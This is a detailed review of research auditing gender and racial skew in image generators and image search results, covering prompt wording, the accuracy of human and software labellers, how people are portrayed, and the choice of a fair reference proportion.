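Seemingly harmless prompt details greatly changed the gender balance of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. For engineers, prompts that the language model wrote without guidance produced 21% women, and the search for women raised this to 68%. For nurses, the unguided prompts produced 40% men and the search for men raised this to 61%, although the same generator had produced no male nurses under the four short templates. The two studies used different software to label the pictures, but labeling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

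The search also found weaknesses in models that other researchers had already adjusted to reduce bias. One adjusted version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 49% men on the curated job list but 76% on prompts from the search. Another produced 31% men on the list and 67% on the search prompts. As with the improved results for "CEO", the adjustments worked on the familiar test but much less well on similar wording.

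These are deliberately extreme cases, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would meet such a skew. Some prompts are also less neutral than intended. Plitsis and colleagues filtered out prompts that revealed the gender, which removed more than a fifth of them in some experiments with the larger λ. But one of their published examples describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, which is close to specifying a woman. The phrase "with intense focus" is better evidence of a skew, because nothing in it describes a man.

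### What people actually type

Researchers or their software chose all the wording discussed so far. A more basic objection is that people seldom search for bare job titles, as the 54,070 real searches that Gleason and colleagues collected suggest. Of these, 1,481, or under 3%, were left after the team kept only open-ended searches for people and removed those with sexual images. A search for "nurse" or "engineer" would normally be among the 1,481, so bare job titles can make up only a small part of what people look for. However, the figure counts distinct queries, so a title that fifty people typed would count once.

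The choice of queries also affects the findings. Gleason and colleagues had people label the results for 220 of the remaining searches, such as "tuxedo", "tattoo" and "stretching". Slightly more than half of the people pictured looked like women, and the share did not differ significantly from women's share of the US population in any of the 15 largest categories. The uncertainty ranges were wide (19% to 48% for sports, for example), so the study could have missed moderate skews. But it did not find the general shortage of women seen in the occupation audits. The clearer skews were towards light skin and youth, with more than 80% of the people looking 40 or younger.

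The usual defense of using a bare job title is that it reveals whom the system shows when the user doesn't specify anyone. Naik and Nushi make this argument for neutral prompts and add that other software may use a model's internal representations without anyone writing a careful prompt.

The search data support both the objection and the reply that defaults matter even if few people search for job titles. As people refined a search, they became more likely to add a word for gender or race, for example going from "fall outfits" to "fall outfits for women" and then "fall outfits for black women". Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word "Black" in a search for people. If the default doesn't include them, some users have to type more to get what others get straight away.

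Both arguments change when applied to generators. People usually write longer prompts than search queries, so bare job titles are presumably even rarer in prompts. But none of the generator audits described here took its prompts from a record of what users type, so the objection is plausible and unmeasured. A longer prompt can also still leave the generator to fill in a default. For example, "An engineer at a desk, looking serious" doesn't specify the engineer's gender.

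The argument for measuring defaults is weaker for generators than for search engines. "Doctor" is a complete search query, and it returns one page of results at a given time and place. Auditors of generators usually put the job title in a template, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a different default for each of four templates. A generator's default is still worth measuring, but it depends on both the job and the wording, and nobody has established which wording is normal.

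### Prompts that aren't about jobs

Job titles may be a small part of what people ask for, and Girrbach and colleagues found that they are not typical of the rest. Besides the 575 occupations, their prompts covered 1,405 activities that US workers had described doing recently, 737 places from a database of scenes, and 500 common objects.

Occupations gave the most polarised results, and most of them produced almost only men. For objects, the shares of women clustered around 40%. The shares for activities were spread more evenly, though many activities still produced mostly men, and places produced far more men than women. Averaged over the five models, women made up about 96% of the people in nursing jobs and 1% in construction jobs, but 68% of those doing laundry and 34% of those in prompts about ordinary work.

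Girrbach and colleagues conclude that most earlier research had studied a particularly extreme case. Some of the male dominance may come from the official list, which has many separate titles for manual trades, but that can't explain why so many individual jobs produced only one gender. An occupation list is therefore a good way to detect gender associations in a generator, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how strong they are in everyday use.

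The activities are probably closer to everyday use, but they too come from what people do, not from what they ask a generator to draw. The skew also appears when no job is named. About 88% of the people shown looking after babies were women, and about 97% of those shown mowing lawns were men.

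## Labelling who is pictured and how they are portrayed

An auditor can report that 16% of the engineers in a set of pictures are women only after a person or a program has labelled the gender of the engineers in every picture. People did the labelling in the first search audits, and software now does most of it. Both make mistakes, which don't always cancel out. For example, Pew Research Center's software misclassified enough faces that pages showing only men appeared to include women.

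### Votes and agreement

A majority vote among three people, which Kay and colleagues used, removes many careless mistakes. Suppose each labeller is wrong about one picture in ten and their mistakes are unrelated. At least two of the three will then be wrong about fewer than 3% of the pictures:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The calculation does not hold if the labellers share an expectation. Three people who all assume that a figure in a helmet is a man will agree, and their majority label will be based on that assumption.

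Auditors usually report agreement as kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement between labellers matters when most pictures show the same gender. If two people each call 90% of the engineers men, they will agree on about 82% of the pictures even if they label at random. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

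Kappa is usually high for perceived gender. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.86 between two people who labelled 6,000 generated pictures. Perceived race is harder to label consistently. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 between two people who labelled 300 generated faces, but agreement on the Hispanic category was only 0.46. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two people who labelled generated portraits disagreed with each other about race roughly as often as either disagreed with the best software, so no program could have matched both of them on every portrait.

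### Software labellers on generated faces

Auditors label pictures with three main kinds of software. Face classifiers such as FairFace and DeepFace find a face and assign it to a category learned from labelled photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scores a picture against phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and the picture gets the label of the higher-scoring phrase. Some auditors add a confidence threshold and discard any picture whose top phrase scores below, say, 90%. Vision-language models answer a written question about the picture. Mucher's team, for example, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one of five racial categories.

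Many of the classifiers were trained on real photographs, so their error rates on photographs may not apply to generated faces. Lyu and colleagues tested seven labellers on their 6,000 pictures, generated by Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. The table gives the results for six of the labellers, using only pictures in which people could tell the gender. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of women that the software would report for a set that is half women.

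| Labeller | Clear pictures kept | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Women reported in an evenly split set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 97% | 90% | 46% |
| CLIP with a 90% threshold | 19% | 100% | 94% | 47% |
| BLIP-2 (vision-language model) | 64% | 99% | 88% | 45% |
| FairFace | 98% | 99% | 88% | 45% |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 99% | 81% | 41% |
| Face++ | 98% | 98% | 77% | 39% |

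The seventh classifier, a version of CLIP meant to set aside pictures with uncertain labels, labelled only 37% of the women correctly. All seven made more mistakes on women than on men, so labelling errors alone can make women look under-represented. If a generator produced equal numbers of men and women, an audit with FairFace would show a skew of about −5 percentage points for women, and an audit with Face++ would show about −11.

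Classifier errors are much less likely to change the conclusion when the skew is large. If 4% of the pictured engineers are women, FairFace would report about 5%. Gupta and Brown similarly argue that errors could not plausibly explain why DeepFace classified 76.4% of their pictures as men. They are right about the overall figure. For the true share to be 50%, DeepFace would have had to misclassify more than half of the women, even if it made no mistakes on men. One of the two authors checked 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The sample is small, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, but even 13% is far too low to explain the skew. The check gives less support to results for individual jobs close to an even split, which Gupta and Brown mark as only indicative.

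Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the test. CLIP labelled gender correctly in 95% of the clear pictures that Lyu's team used, but in 87% of the 1,000 generated pictures in *BiasIG* (2026). In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP and FairFace each labelled gender correctly more than 99% of the time and race 95% to 96% of the time. DeepFace was correct 93% of the time on gender and 88% on race.

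Those last figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. The test pictures came from prompts that named the group, such as "a group of three Black women", and the prompt was treated as the correct label. A generator asked for a Black woman is likely to draw someone most viewers would readily describe that way. A prompt for "a plumber" leaves more room for faces that are hard to classify, and an occupation audit has to label those faces. An auditor therefore needs to compare the software's labels with human labels on the audit's own pictures.

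Newer vision-language models label gender more accurately, and two of those tested in *BiasIG* made no mistakes. On race, the untuned vision-language models scored between 74% and 89%, and one rose to 99% after extra training for the task.

The direction of a labelling error can matter as much as its size. Mucher and colleagues found that Gemini tended to label some people as Hispanic when human reviewers called them white. They also found that Imagen 4 Fast, a recent Google generator, showed about 20% too many white people for occupations compared with US census data. Because Gemini's error lowers the count of white people, human labels would probably have shown an even larger excess. But the same error weakens their other finding that Imagen showed too many Hispanic people when the prompt named a place.

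### Pictures that nobody can label

In the audit by Kay and colleagues, the labellers reached a majority on only 64% of the firefighter pictures. Suppose that all of those firefighters looked like men. The share of women among the labelled pictures would then be zero, but the share among all the pictures could be anywhere from zero to 36%. More generally, if labellers can settle a fraction L of the pictures and women make up a share w of those, the share of women in the full set lies between two limits:

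lower limit = L × w

upper limit = L × w + (1 − L)

None of the ways to handle the other 36% is neutral. Using only the labelled pictures assumes that the people in silhouette have the same gender balance as those whose faces are visible. Counting the silhouettes as men, as some labellers did, builds the stereotype into the measurement. Dropping firefighters, as Kay and colleagues did, removes a heavily male occupation from the audit.

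Image-tagging software can miss many pictures with little effect on the measured gender balance if it misses women and men at similar rates. *Competent Men and Warm Women* (Otterbacher, Bates and Clough, 2017) used such software to identify men and women in Bing image results. The software found only 60% of the photographs that people had labelled as showing women and 67% of those labelled as showing men, missing more than a third overall. Women would make up about 31% of the photographs it assigned to one gender, compared with 32% according to the human labels.

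A confidence threshold on CLIP can distort bias measurements much more. With a 90% cut-off, CLIP discarded 81% of the clear pictures in the test by Lyu's team and overstated Dreamlike's gender bias by 27%. It also ranked Dreamlike as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3, although Dreamlike was the least biased of the three models according to the human labels.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the error to the number of clear pictures that the threshold removed. Their scoring formula helps to explain why removing pictures inflates the result. For each prompt, they calculate:

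score = |men − women| / (men + women)

They then average the scores over all the prompts. A prompt that produces ten men and ten women scores 0. But they made only 20 pictures per prompt, and on average only about three passed the threshold. Three pictures can't be split evenly, so two men and one woman score 0.33, and three men score 1. Three pictures drawn at random from an evenly split set of 20 would score almost 0.5 on average. This effect is largest for the least biased model, which fits the size of the error for Dreamlike. The pictures that pass the threshold may also look more stereotypically male or female than the rest, but the small numbers alone could explain a good part of the overestimate.

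Without a threshold, CLIP assigns a gender to every picture, including those that contain no person. Human labellers could not determine a gender in about 12% of the 6,000 pictures, because the picture showed nobody, several people or someone without a visible face. Lyu and colleagues therefore built a labeller that first looks for a single clear face and then applies CLIP. Its bias scores were within 1.3% of those from human labels for all three models. However, they designed it after studying errors on the same pictures, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

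### No identity behind the picture

An auditor can sometimes check a photograph's label against the person's own identity, for instance by finding a firefighter's name in a news caption and looking for a biography. A firefighter in a generated image has no identity to check, so "accuracy" on generated faces means agreement with human viewers or with the prompt. Mucher and colleagues state that race has no possible ground truth, especially in artificial images.

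In a search result, the firefighter in the dark uniform has a gender that the picture doesn't show, so a photograph without a gender label counts as missing data. A generated silhouette has no hidden gender, so "no visible gender" describes it completely, and an auditor can report such pictures as a third category alongside men and women. If 36% of a generator's firefighters were silhouettes, that would be a finding about how it depicts firefighters.

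Labour statistics count how workers describe themselves. Labels on photographs are an imperfect estimate of how the people pictured would describe themselves. Generated figures can't describe themselves, so their labels only describe how viewers would classify them. Comparing generated pictures with the workforce can still be useful, because viewers form impressions from appearance, but the workforce and image percentages measure different things. Most of these audits also allow only two genders, so they can't detect whether a generator ever depicts non-binary people.

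### Comparing clusters instead of assigning labels

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tried to avoid labelling altogether. They argue that generated figures have no inherent gender or ethnicity, although they do have features that viewers read as signs of them. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2, all released in 2022, in four steps:

1. They asked for portraits of people at work and varied the words for gender and ethnicity. Four gender wordings and 17 ethnicity wordings gave 68 prompts and 2,040 pictures.
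2. A vision-language model converted each picture into a list of numbers that captured how the person looked.
3. A clustering program sorted the 2,040 pictures into 24 groups with similar numbers.
4. They made new pictures for 146 professions, without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and counted how many were closest to each group.

One group accounted for 40% of the profession pictures. The portraits in it came mainly from prompts that described the person as white or Caucasian and either asked for a man or gave no gender. Groups in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender wordings accounted for a much smaller share of the profession pictures. In the middle fifth of jobs ranked by share of women, where women made up 47% of US workers, these groups contained 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% of those from DALL·E 2.

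The method can also show patterns for ethnicity. The Black share of the US workforce rose from 5% in the jobs with the fewest Black workers to 22% in those with the most. The share of DALL·E 2 pictures in groups associated with the word "Black" stayed between 3% and 5% across these jobs.

The first drawback is that these percentages are hard to interpret. A picture in a "woman" group resembles portraits that the generators made when asked for women, but the group also contains portraits from other prompts. If 6% of the pictures fell in these groups, it doesn't follow that 6% showed women, yet Luccioni and colleagues set the figures beside workforce percentages as though both measured the same thing. They also had to decide which groups to count as associated with women or Black people, so the method still relies on categories at a later stage.

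A second drawback is that the method uses the generators' own pictures as the point of comparison. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical headdresses in portraits of Native Americans. If a group forms around headdresses, a Native American accountant in a suit may end up in another group. The method would then measure how often the generator repeats its own stereotype, and could miss people who don't fit it. The results also depend on the choice of 24 groups and on the vision-language model, which has its own biases.

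For gender, clustering gave much the same overall result as a simpler method, in which Luccioni and colleagues had another program caption the profession pictures and then counted the gendered words. Averaged across jobs, the "woman" clusters contained about 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 34% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 18% from DALL·E 2. Among captions with a gendered word, 38%, 33% and 20% mentioned a woman, respectively. Clustering seems more worthwhile for ethnicity, where even people often disagree about the label.

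### How search results portray workers

Even an accurate count of the women in search results would miss how they are portrayed. Kay and colleagues described a "sexy construction worker problem" in their results, where many of the women pictured as construction workers were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly didn't do the job. Counting these pictures as women in construction makes the results look more balanced.

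To measure portrayal, the researchers took the top eight pictures of men and the top eight of women for each job. They first asked people to describe each person in five adjectives of their own, but this proved too difficult, so at least three people rated each picture on eight fixed adjectives instead: attractive, provocative, sexy, professional, competent, inappropriate, trustworthy and weird. The analysis adjusted for differences between individual raters and between male and female raters.

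People whose gender matched the majority in their job looked slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate and provocative. This applied to both genders, so a male nurse would tend to score lower on professionalism than a female nurse, and a female construction worker lower than a male one.

Kay and colleagues offer two explanations and can't choose between them. Pictures of people in the minority may really be worse, as with the caricatures, or raters may have marked down ordinary pictures because they didn't expect a woman in that job. If the second explanation is right, part of the measured bias comes from the raters.

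Replacing people with software doesn't remove this problem. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an attractiveness classifier mislabelled 23% of generated female faces and 9% of male ones. Other features are easier to label, though still harder for software than for people. Kolli and colleagues had three people describe 1,200 generated pictures using 23 questions. The people agreed with each other 91% of the time and with the automatic labels 83% of the time.

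### Searching for traits instead of jobs

Otterbacher's team searched for character traits instead of job titles. They used the query "person" and 68 phrases such as "intelligent person" and "emotional person", and requested up to 1,000 pictures for each from the British, American, Indian and South African versions of Bing. Labour statistics contain no reference distribution for such traits, so the team compared the results for each trait with those for the other traits and for "person".

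The results for "person" included more than twice as many photographs of men as of women. A clustering program sorted the traits into three groups. In the male group, which included "ambitious", "competent", "intelligent" and "rational", 38% of photographs showed men and 19% showed women. In the female group, which included "emotional", "sensitive" and "warm", 37% showed women and 23% showed men. The remaining photographs showed mixed-gender groups or people whom the software couldn't classify.

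Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that Bing reproduced the stereotype of competent men and warm women. Their lists of traits only partly fit this. "Caring", "affectionate" and "friendly" were neutral, while "self-confident" and "detached" were in the female group and "gullible" and "lazy" in the male one. "Fair person" was also in the female group, perhaps because "fair" can describe hair or skin. The British and South African results shared nearly 80% of their pictures, so the four versions of Bing are not independent tests.

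They then looked at portrayal by counting software-generated tags related to power, such as "success", and to sex. In searches for "person", 64% of the photographs of men had power-related tags, compared with 35% of those of women. Adding "competent" to the search raised the figure for men to 71% and lowered it for women to 26%. They interpret this as backlash, a penalty for people who go against a stereotype.

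The sexual tags show a large gender gap but no similar backlash. They appeared on 35% of the photographs of women for "person", compared with 2% of those of men, and on 24% of those of "competent" women. But the same software that produced the tags also classified people as men or women, and the list of sexual words included "love". Some of the gap could come from how the software labels women rather than what the pictures show.

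### "Intelligent person" on four search engines

In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) compared Google, Bing, China's Baidu and Russia's Yandex. In March 2021, they ran English searches from 240 automated browsers in the United States and Britain and collected about the first 100 pictures each time. Amazon's image recognition software labelled the faces, and a research assistant checked them all and corrected false labels. The analysis left out the 31% of pictures that had several faces or none.

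Ulloa and colleagues report odds ratios, which need some care. They divide the odds that a picture shows a woman by the odds that it shows a man. Each picture shows one or the other, so this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of a woman. For Bing and "person" it is 0.23, which they describe as showing men four times as often as women. The square root is 0.48, or about two men for each woman. The same conversion gives 30% women for "intelligent person" on Google, which matches the percentage in the study's own chart. Converted in this way, the shares of women are:

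| Search engine | "Person" | "Intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% |

Bing's figure for "person" is close to the one from the 2017 study. In that study's British results, people labelled 27% of the photographs as showing women and 55% as showing men, so about a third of the photographs with a clear gender showed women.

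Google's results for "person" were balanced by gender, but not when the query included "intelligent". Ulloa and colleagues take this as a sign that any correction by Google was superficial. As with "CEO United States", though, the added word may simply bring up different pictures, such as portraits of famous scientists. On Yandex, by contrast, there were slightly more women among intelligent people.

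The study also measured facial prominence, the height of the head divided by the height of the visible body. A close-up of a face scores near 1 and a full-length picture scores much lower. Earlier experiments found that viewers rate people as more intelligent and assertive when the face takes up more of the picture. Psychologists call the tendency to show men's faces more prominently "face-ism".

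On Google, women scored 0.06 lower than men on facial prominence for "person" and 0.20 lower for "intelligent person". Bing showed no clear difference for "person" and a small one for "intelligent person". On Yandex, men had less prominent faces than women for "person". Across all 24 comparisons of counts and facial prominence, 13 disadvantaged women, four disadvantaged men and seven showed no clear difference. The results tended to disadvantage women, but they varied greatly with the search engine audited.

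### "Competent person" in three generators

The closest counterpart for generators is Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*. They made 1,344 pictures with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in two rounds, in March and early April 2025. For the counts, they asked each generator for 64 colour portrait photographs of "a person", "a warm person" and "a competent person". One author labelled every picture, and a second labelled a fifth of them and agreed every time. The table gives the share of women.

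| Generator | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |
| All three | 73% | 71% | 23% |

"Competent" lowered the share of women in all three generators, much as "intelligent" did on three of the four search engines. Stable Diffusion XL produced no women in 64 pictures of competent people, although a sample of that size doesn't prove that it never would. "Warm" had no clear effect. Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney already showed mostly women without it, so their share of women couldn't rise much, but DALL·E 3's share could have risen much further and didn't.

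Weinmann and colleagues had predicted more men for "person" and were surprised by the high shares of women. They suggest that companies may have overcorrected an earlier bias, and point to measures announced by OpenAI, the maker of DALL·E. But DALL·E 3 produced an even split. The large surplus of women came from the other two generators, so this explanation needs evidence about the companies behind them. A different default in the pictures labelled "portrait" could also have produced the surplus.

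The combined figures hide these differences. No single generator produced close to 73% women for "person", and Midjourney's 42% for "competent person" is statistically compatible with an even split. An auditor who tested only Midjourney would have found either a majority of women or no clear gender imbalance, depending on the prompt.

To study portrayal, Weinmann and colleagues used another 768 pictures, half generated from the prompt "man" and half from "woman". Naming the gender in the prompt avoids errors in labelling it. However, the way a generator depicts women when the prompt is "woman" may differ from the way it depicts the women who appear when the prompt is for an engineer.

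On average, men's faces filled 13% of the picture and women's 10%. The difference appeared in DALL·E 3 and Midjourney but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which showed nearly everyone close up. These numbers can't be compared directly with those for search engines, because Weinmann and colleagues measured the area of the face and Ulloa's team measured its height.

Everyone smiled in the DALL·E 3 pictures and 97% did in those from Stable Diffusion XL, but only two people smiled in all of Midjourney's. Counting smiles would have shown differences between the generators but almost nothing about gender. Weinmann and colleagues therefore used a finer measure than they had planned and recorded the curve of the lips in the pictures from DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. Women's lips curved by 16.6 degrees on average and men's by 14.0, in line with Sun and colleagues' finding that women had stronger smiles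 in pictures from DALL·E 2.

Women also tilted their heads more than men did, at 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6. Body-language researchers associate a tilted head with low dominance. The gap was largest in DALL·E 3, small in Stable Diffusion XL and absent in Midjourney. Weinmann and colleagues replaced 59 Midjourney pictures with hidden or partly hidden faces because the software needed a visible face to measure. The study therefore can't show whether Midjourney hides women's faces more often than men's.

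## Which proportion counts as unskewed

At the end of their 2015 paper, Kay and colleagues set out three ways to redesign image search results for occupations. The stereotype design keeps or increases the existing exaggeration. The reality design matches women's share of the results to their share of the workforce. The balanced design moves every occupation to or toward an equal split.

All three designs have drawbacks. Stereotyped results might please users, and the search company would have little to fix, because pictures of the majority gender already tend to look professional. But over time they could make people's beliefs about jobs less accurate and narrow their career choices. The reality design would have needed only small changes in 2013. The balanced design needs good pictures of the minority gender, such as female construction workers who aren't sexualised caricatures, and it leaves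 users with fewer pictures of a typical worker. Kay and colleagues thought the balanced design might eventually make jobs seem less gendered, but they declined to recommend any of the three.

Researchers who study image generators now use two of these designs as standards of fairness, which Smith and colleagues call proportional representation and demographic parity. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, add a standard that Kay and colleagues didn't consider, the deliberate over-representation of a disadvantaged group. Their example is a request for ten pictures of chief executives, given that women run about 10% of the 500 largest US companies.

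| Design for search | Standard for generators | Women among ten chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | None | 0 |
| Reality | Proportional representation, or proportional equality | 1 |
| Balanced | Demographic parity, or uniform equality | 5 |
| None | Substantive equality | More than 5, up to 10 |

Smith and colleagues also describe performance parity, which requires a generator to draw every group equally well. This criterion concerns image quality and needs no reference distribution.

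### One generator, six scores

Take an invented job in which women make up 30% of the workforce and 28% of the people in search results. A generator shows 20% women. Its skew depends on the reference:

| Reference | Women in the reference | Skew of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who expect 25% women | 25% | −5 points |
| Search results | 28% | −8 points |
| Labour statistics | 30% | −10 points |
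| Equal split | 50% | −30 points |
| Deliberate over-representation, with a target of 60% | 60% | −40 points |
| Viewers who want only the typical worker, a man | 0% | +20 points |

Whether an update counts as an improvement can also depend on the reference proportion. Suppose a new version of the generator raises the share of women from 20% to 45%. The skew shrinks from −30 points to −5 when measured against an equal split, but grows from −10 to +15 when measured against a workforce that is 30% women.

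The choice of benchmark can also change the sign of the measured bias in real audits. In the pictures that Gupta and Brown made with three older versions of Stable Diffusion, 12% to 20% of the pilots were women, compared with 9% of US pilots. Women were over-represented by 3 to 11 percentage points relative to the workforce (the smallest surplus could be chance) but under-represented by 30 to 38 points relative to an equal split. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in 2024, showed only 2% women, which is below both benchmarks.

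*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* gives enough data to score the same pictures in three ways. The pictures came from commercial generators in July and August 2025, and the table shows the skew for men.

| Type of job | Men in the pictures | Against the US workforce | Against the global workforce | Against an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | +11.9 | +8.5 | +43.0 |
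| Not stereotyped | 68.3% | +18.5 | +15.6 | +18.3 |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | +5.5 | +2.8 | −27.5 |

The paper concludes that the generators amplify gender stereotypes relative to real labour data, but its own figures support this only for stereotypically male jobs. In stereotypically female jobs, men were slightly more common in the pictures than in the workforce, so on average those pictures were less stereotyped than reality. The pictures exaggerate stereotypes in both groups of jobs only if the benchmark is an equal split between men and women.

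Girrbach and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in some models. Jobs held mostly by men almost always looked even more male in the pictures than in the US workforce. In jobs held mostly by women, the Flux models more often increased the female majority and the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it.

### The case for each reference

Anyone can check labour statistics, and they suit a user who wants to know what a profession looks like. But an auditor has to match each prompt to an official category, and that choice can determine the result. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women in the United States) or a housekeeping cleaner (89%). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Their four models showed 8% to 20% women, so the shortfall is 9 to 21 points against janitors and 69 to 81 points against housekeepers.

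The study counted cleaners among the historically female jobs, although by its own reference figure most cleaners are men. This affects one of its headline results, that men made up 57.6% of the people pictured in those jobs. Without cleaners, the figure falls to about 54%.

The share of women among chief executives depends on which executives are counted. Women make up 31% of the broad official category, about three times their share at the 500 largest companies. The audit of 13 generators had four language models look up the share of men in each job and used the median of their answers. For US jobs, the answers typically differed by about four percentage points, which is close to the whole skew for stereotypically female jobs.

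Even pictures that match the workforce exactly may be unfair. If employers have kept women out of a job, the statistics will reflect that exclusion, and a generator that matches them will reproduce it.

An equal split doesn't require the auditor to find a matching category in labour statistics. It therefore works for prompts such as "a person walking a dog", which those statistics don't cover, and it doesn't treat the current workforce as a model to copy. For race, however, an equal split depends on how many groups the auditor recognises. The target is 20% for each of five racial categories, but 10% for each tone on a ten-tone skin scale. Merging two categories changes the target even if the pictures stay the same.

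The two main arguments for deliberate over-representation are that a temporary surplus of, for example, women in pictures of executives could draw attention to discrimination, or that it could help make up for past exclusion. Richter and colleagues found that researchers discuss this standard more than they use it. The standard is hard to apply partly because neither argument determines how large the surplus should be or when it should end.

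Search results are a useful reference for people who have switched from searching for pictures to generating them, because the comparison shows whether the new tool changes who appears. But search results are themselves skewed. A generator that matched Google's 2013 results for "CEO" would have counted as unskewed by this measure, even though women made up a far smaller share of those results than of CEOs in the labour statistics.

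### What viewers prefer

In the third of their four studies, Kay and colleagues tested whether people like search results that match a job's gender balance. They reranked real search results to make artificial pages of eight pictures. For each job they made up to seven versions: all men, all women, an equal split, Google's proportions, the workforce proportions, and each of those last two reversed. Each participant saw only one page per job, so that nobody would notice the manipulation. Participants chose one picture for an imagined business presentation and then rated from 1 to 5 how well the page matched the search term.

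Participants tended to choose pictures of the gender that held most of the jobs in an occupation. The statistical model adjusted for how competent, attractive or odd each person looked, so differences in the pictures' quality are unlikely to explain the whole effect. When a woman judged a picture of a man, raising men's share of the job from 25% to 75% multiplied the odds that she would choose it by about 1.6, though the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.06 to 2.4.

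Ratings of whole pages followed the same pattern. More women on the page improved the rating for jobs held mostly by women and lowered it for jobs held mostly by men. Neither gender had a general advantage, and male and female participants didn't clearly differ in how they rated pages.

The published coefficients also give a rough idea of how much the balanced design would lower ratings. For the invented job with 30% women, raising the share of women on the page to 50% would lower the odds of a higher rating by only about 12%. For a job with 10% women, the same balanced page would cut those odds by half or slightly more. Users might therefore hardly notice a balanced page of lawyers but object to a balanced page of mechanics.

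The choice of a single picture is weaker evidence of what people want a whole page of results to show. Someone who needs one recognisable mechanic may choose a man without wanting every mechanic on the page to be a man. If everyone chose that way, all the selected pictures would show men, and the selection would be more stereotyped than the workforce.

Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, directly about proportions. Participants first estimated 15 real proportions, six about gender in the categories under study and nine as distractions. Each participant then saw 11 generated images for one category, each showing ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and chose the image they considered appropriate.

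The categories were chief executive, firefighter, nurse, thief, terrorist and "kindergartner". Participants estimated that only 21% of kindergartners were men, so they evidently took the word to mean a kindergarten teacher.

On average, participants chose proportions close to those they believed to be real. The chosen and believed proportions didn't differ significantly for firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, participants chose proportions somewhat closer to an equal split than those they believed to be real. Answers varied little between women and men, or between people with more and less sexist attitudes.

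"Close" is a loose description of the result for chief executives. Participants believed that 80% of chief executives were men but on average preferred an image with about 66% men, almost halfway to an equal split.

The average also combines very different wishes:

| Choice | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Exactly the believed real share | 26% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 5% |
| The real minority shown as the majority | 12% |
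| Only the majority gender | 14% |

Most of the remaining participants kept the real majority gender in the majority but changed its share, usually by one person in ten. Including exact matches, about six in ten responses were within one person in ten of the believed share. That supports Richter and colleagues' main conclusion, although a sizeable group wanted something else. The 14% who wanted only the majority gender apparently wanted a typical example rather than a cross-section of the profession.

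The 12% may not show much support for deliberate over-representation. About as many participants wanted women to outnumber men among terrorists (13%) as among chief executives (16%), and few people can have meant the answer about terrorists as support for affirmative action. Some of these answers are probably careless or express something other than a view about equality.

The design may also have favoured realistic answers. Participants had just answered 15 questions about real proportions, so they may have treated the image task as another factual question. The nine distractions made it harder to remember an earlier answer, but they were about real proportions too. An image of ten people also makes the gender balance obvious, whereas a generator often shows one person at a time.

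### Why a preference is not a justification

These two studies show that many viewers prefer familiar proportions. As Richter and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't mean that a generator should supply those proportions.

Viewers' expectations and labour statistics are separate references, even for people who want realism, partly because viewers can be wrong about the facts. Participants thought that 24% of nurses were men and 18% of firefighters were women, but official US figures put these shares at about 13% and 8%. A generator that matched the nursing workforce would show a share of men about 11 percentage points lower than participants believed it to be.

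Expectations may also come partly from images. If people have learned from years of skewed images that a job is 80% male, a generator tuned to their expectations will reproduce the skew. Richter and colleagues suggest research on this feedback. Kay and colleagues suggested in 2015 that people might come to rate balanced results more highly as they got used to them.

Finally, a majority of users can be satisfied with pictures that disadvantage a minority. Their preference matters to a company that wants to sell a useful product, but it isn't an adequate response to complaints from the people who are missing from the pictures. Richter and colleagues recommend that designers who depart from users' expectations state openly which values they are following. That recommendation could reasonably apply to designers who follow those expectations too.

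### Targets that nobody defends

Smith and colleagues reviewed research on bias and fairness in image generators and found that papers rarely justify the proportions they treat as fair. Many use a 50/50 split, and others use labour statistics. Smith and colleagues object that both choices assume a value judgement. They add that a generator can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly.

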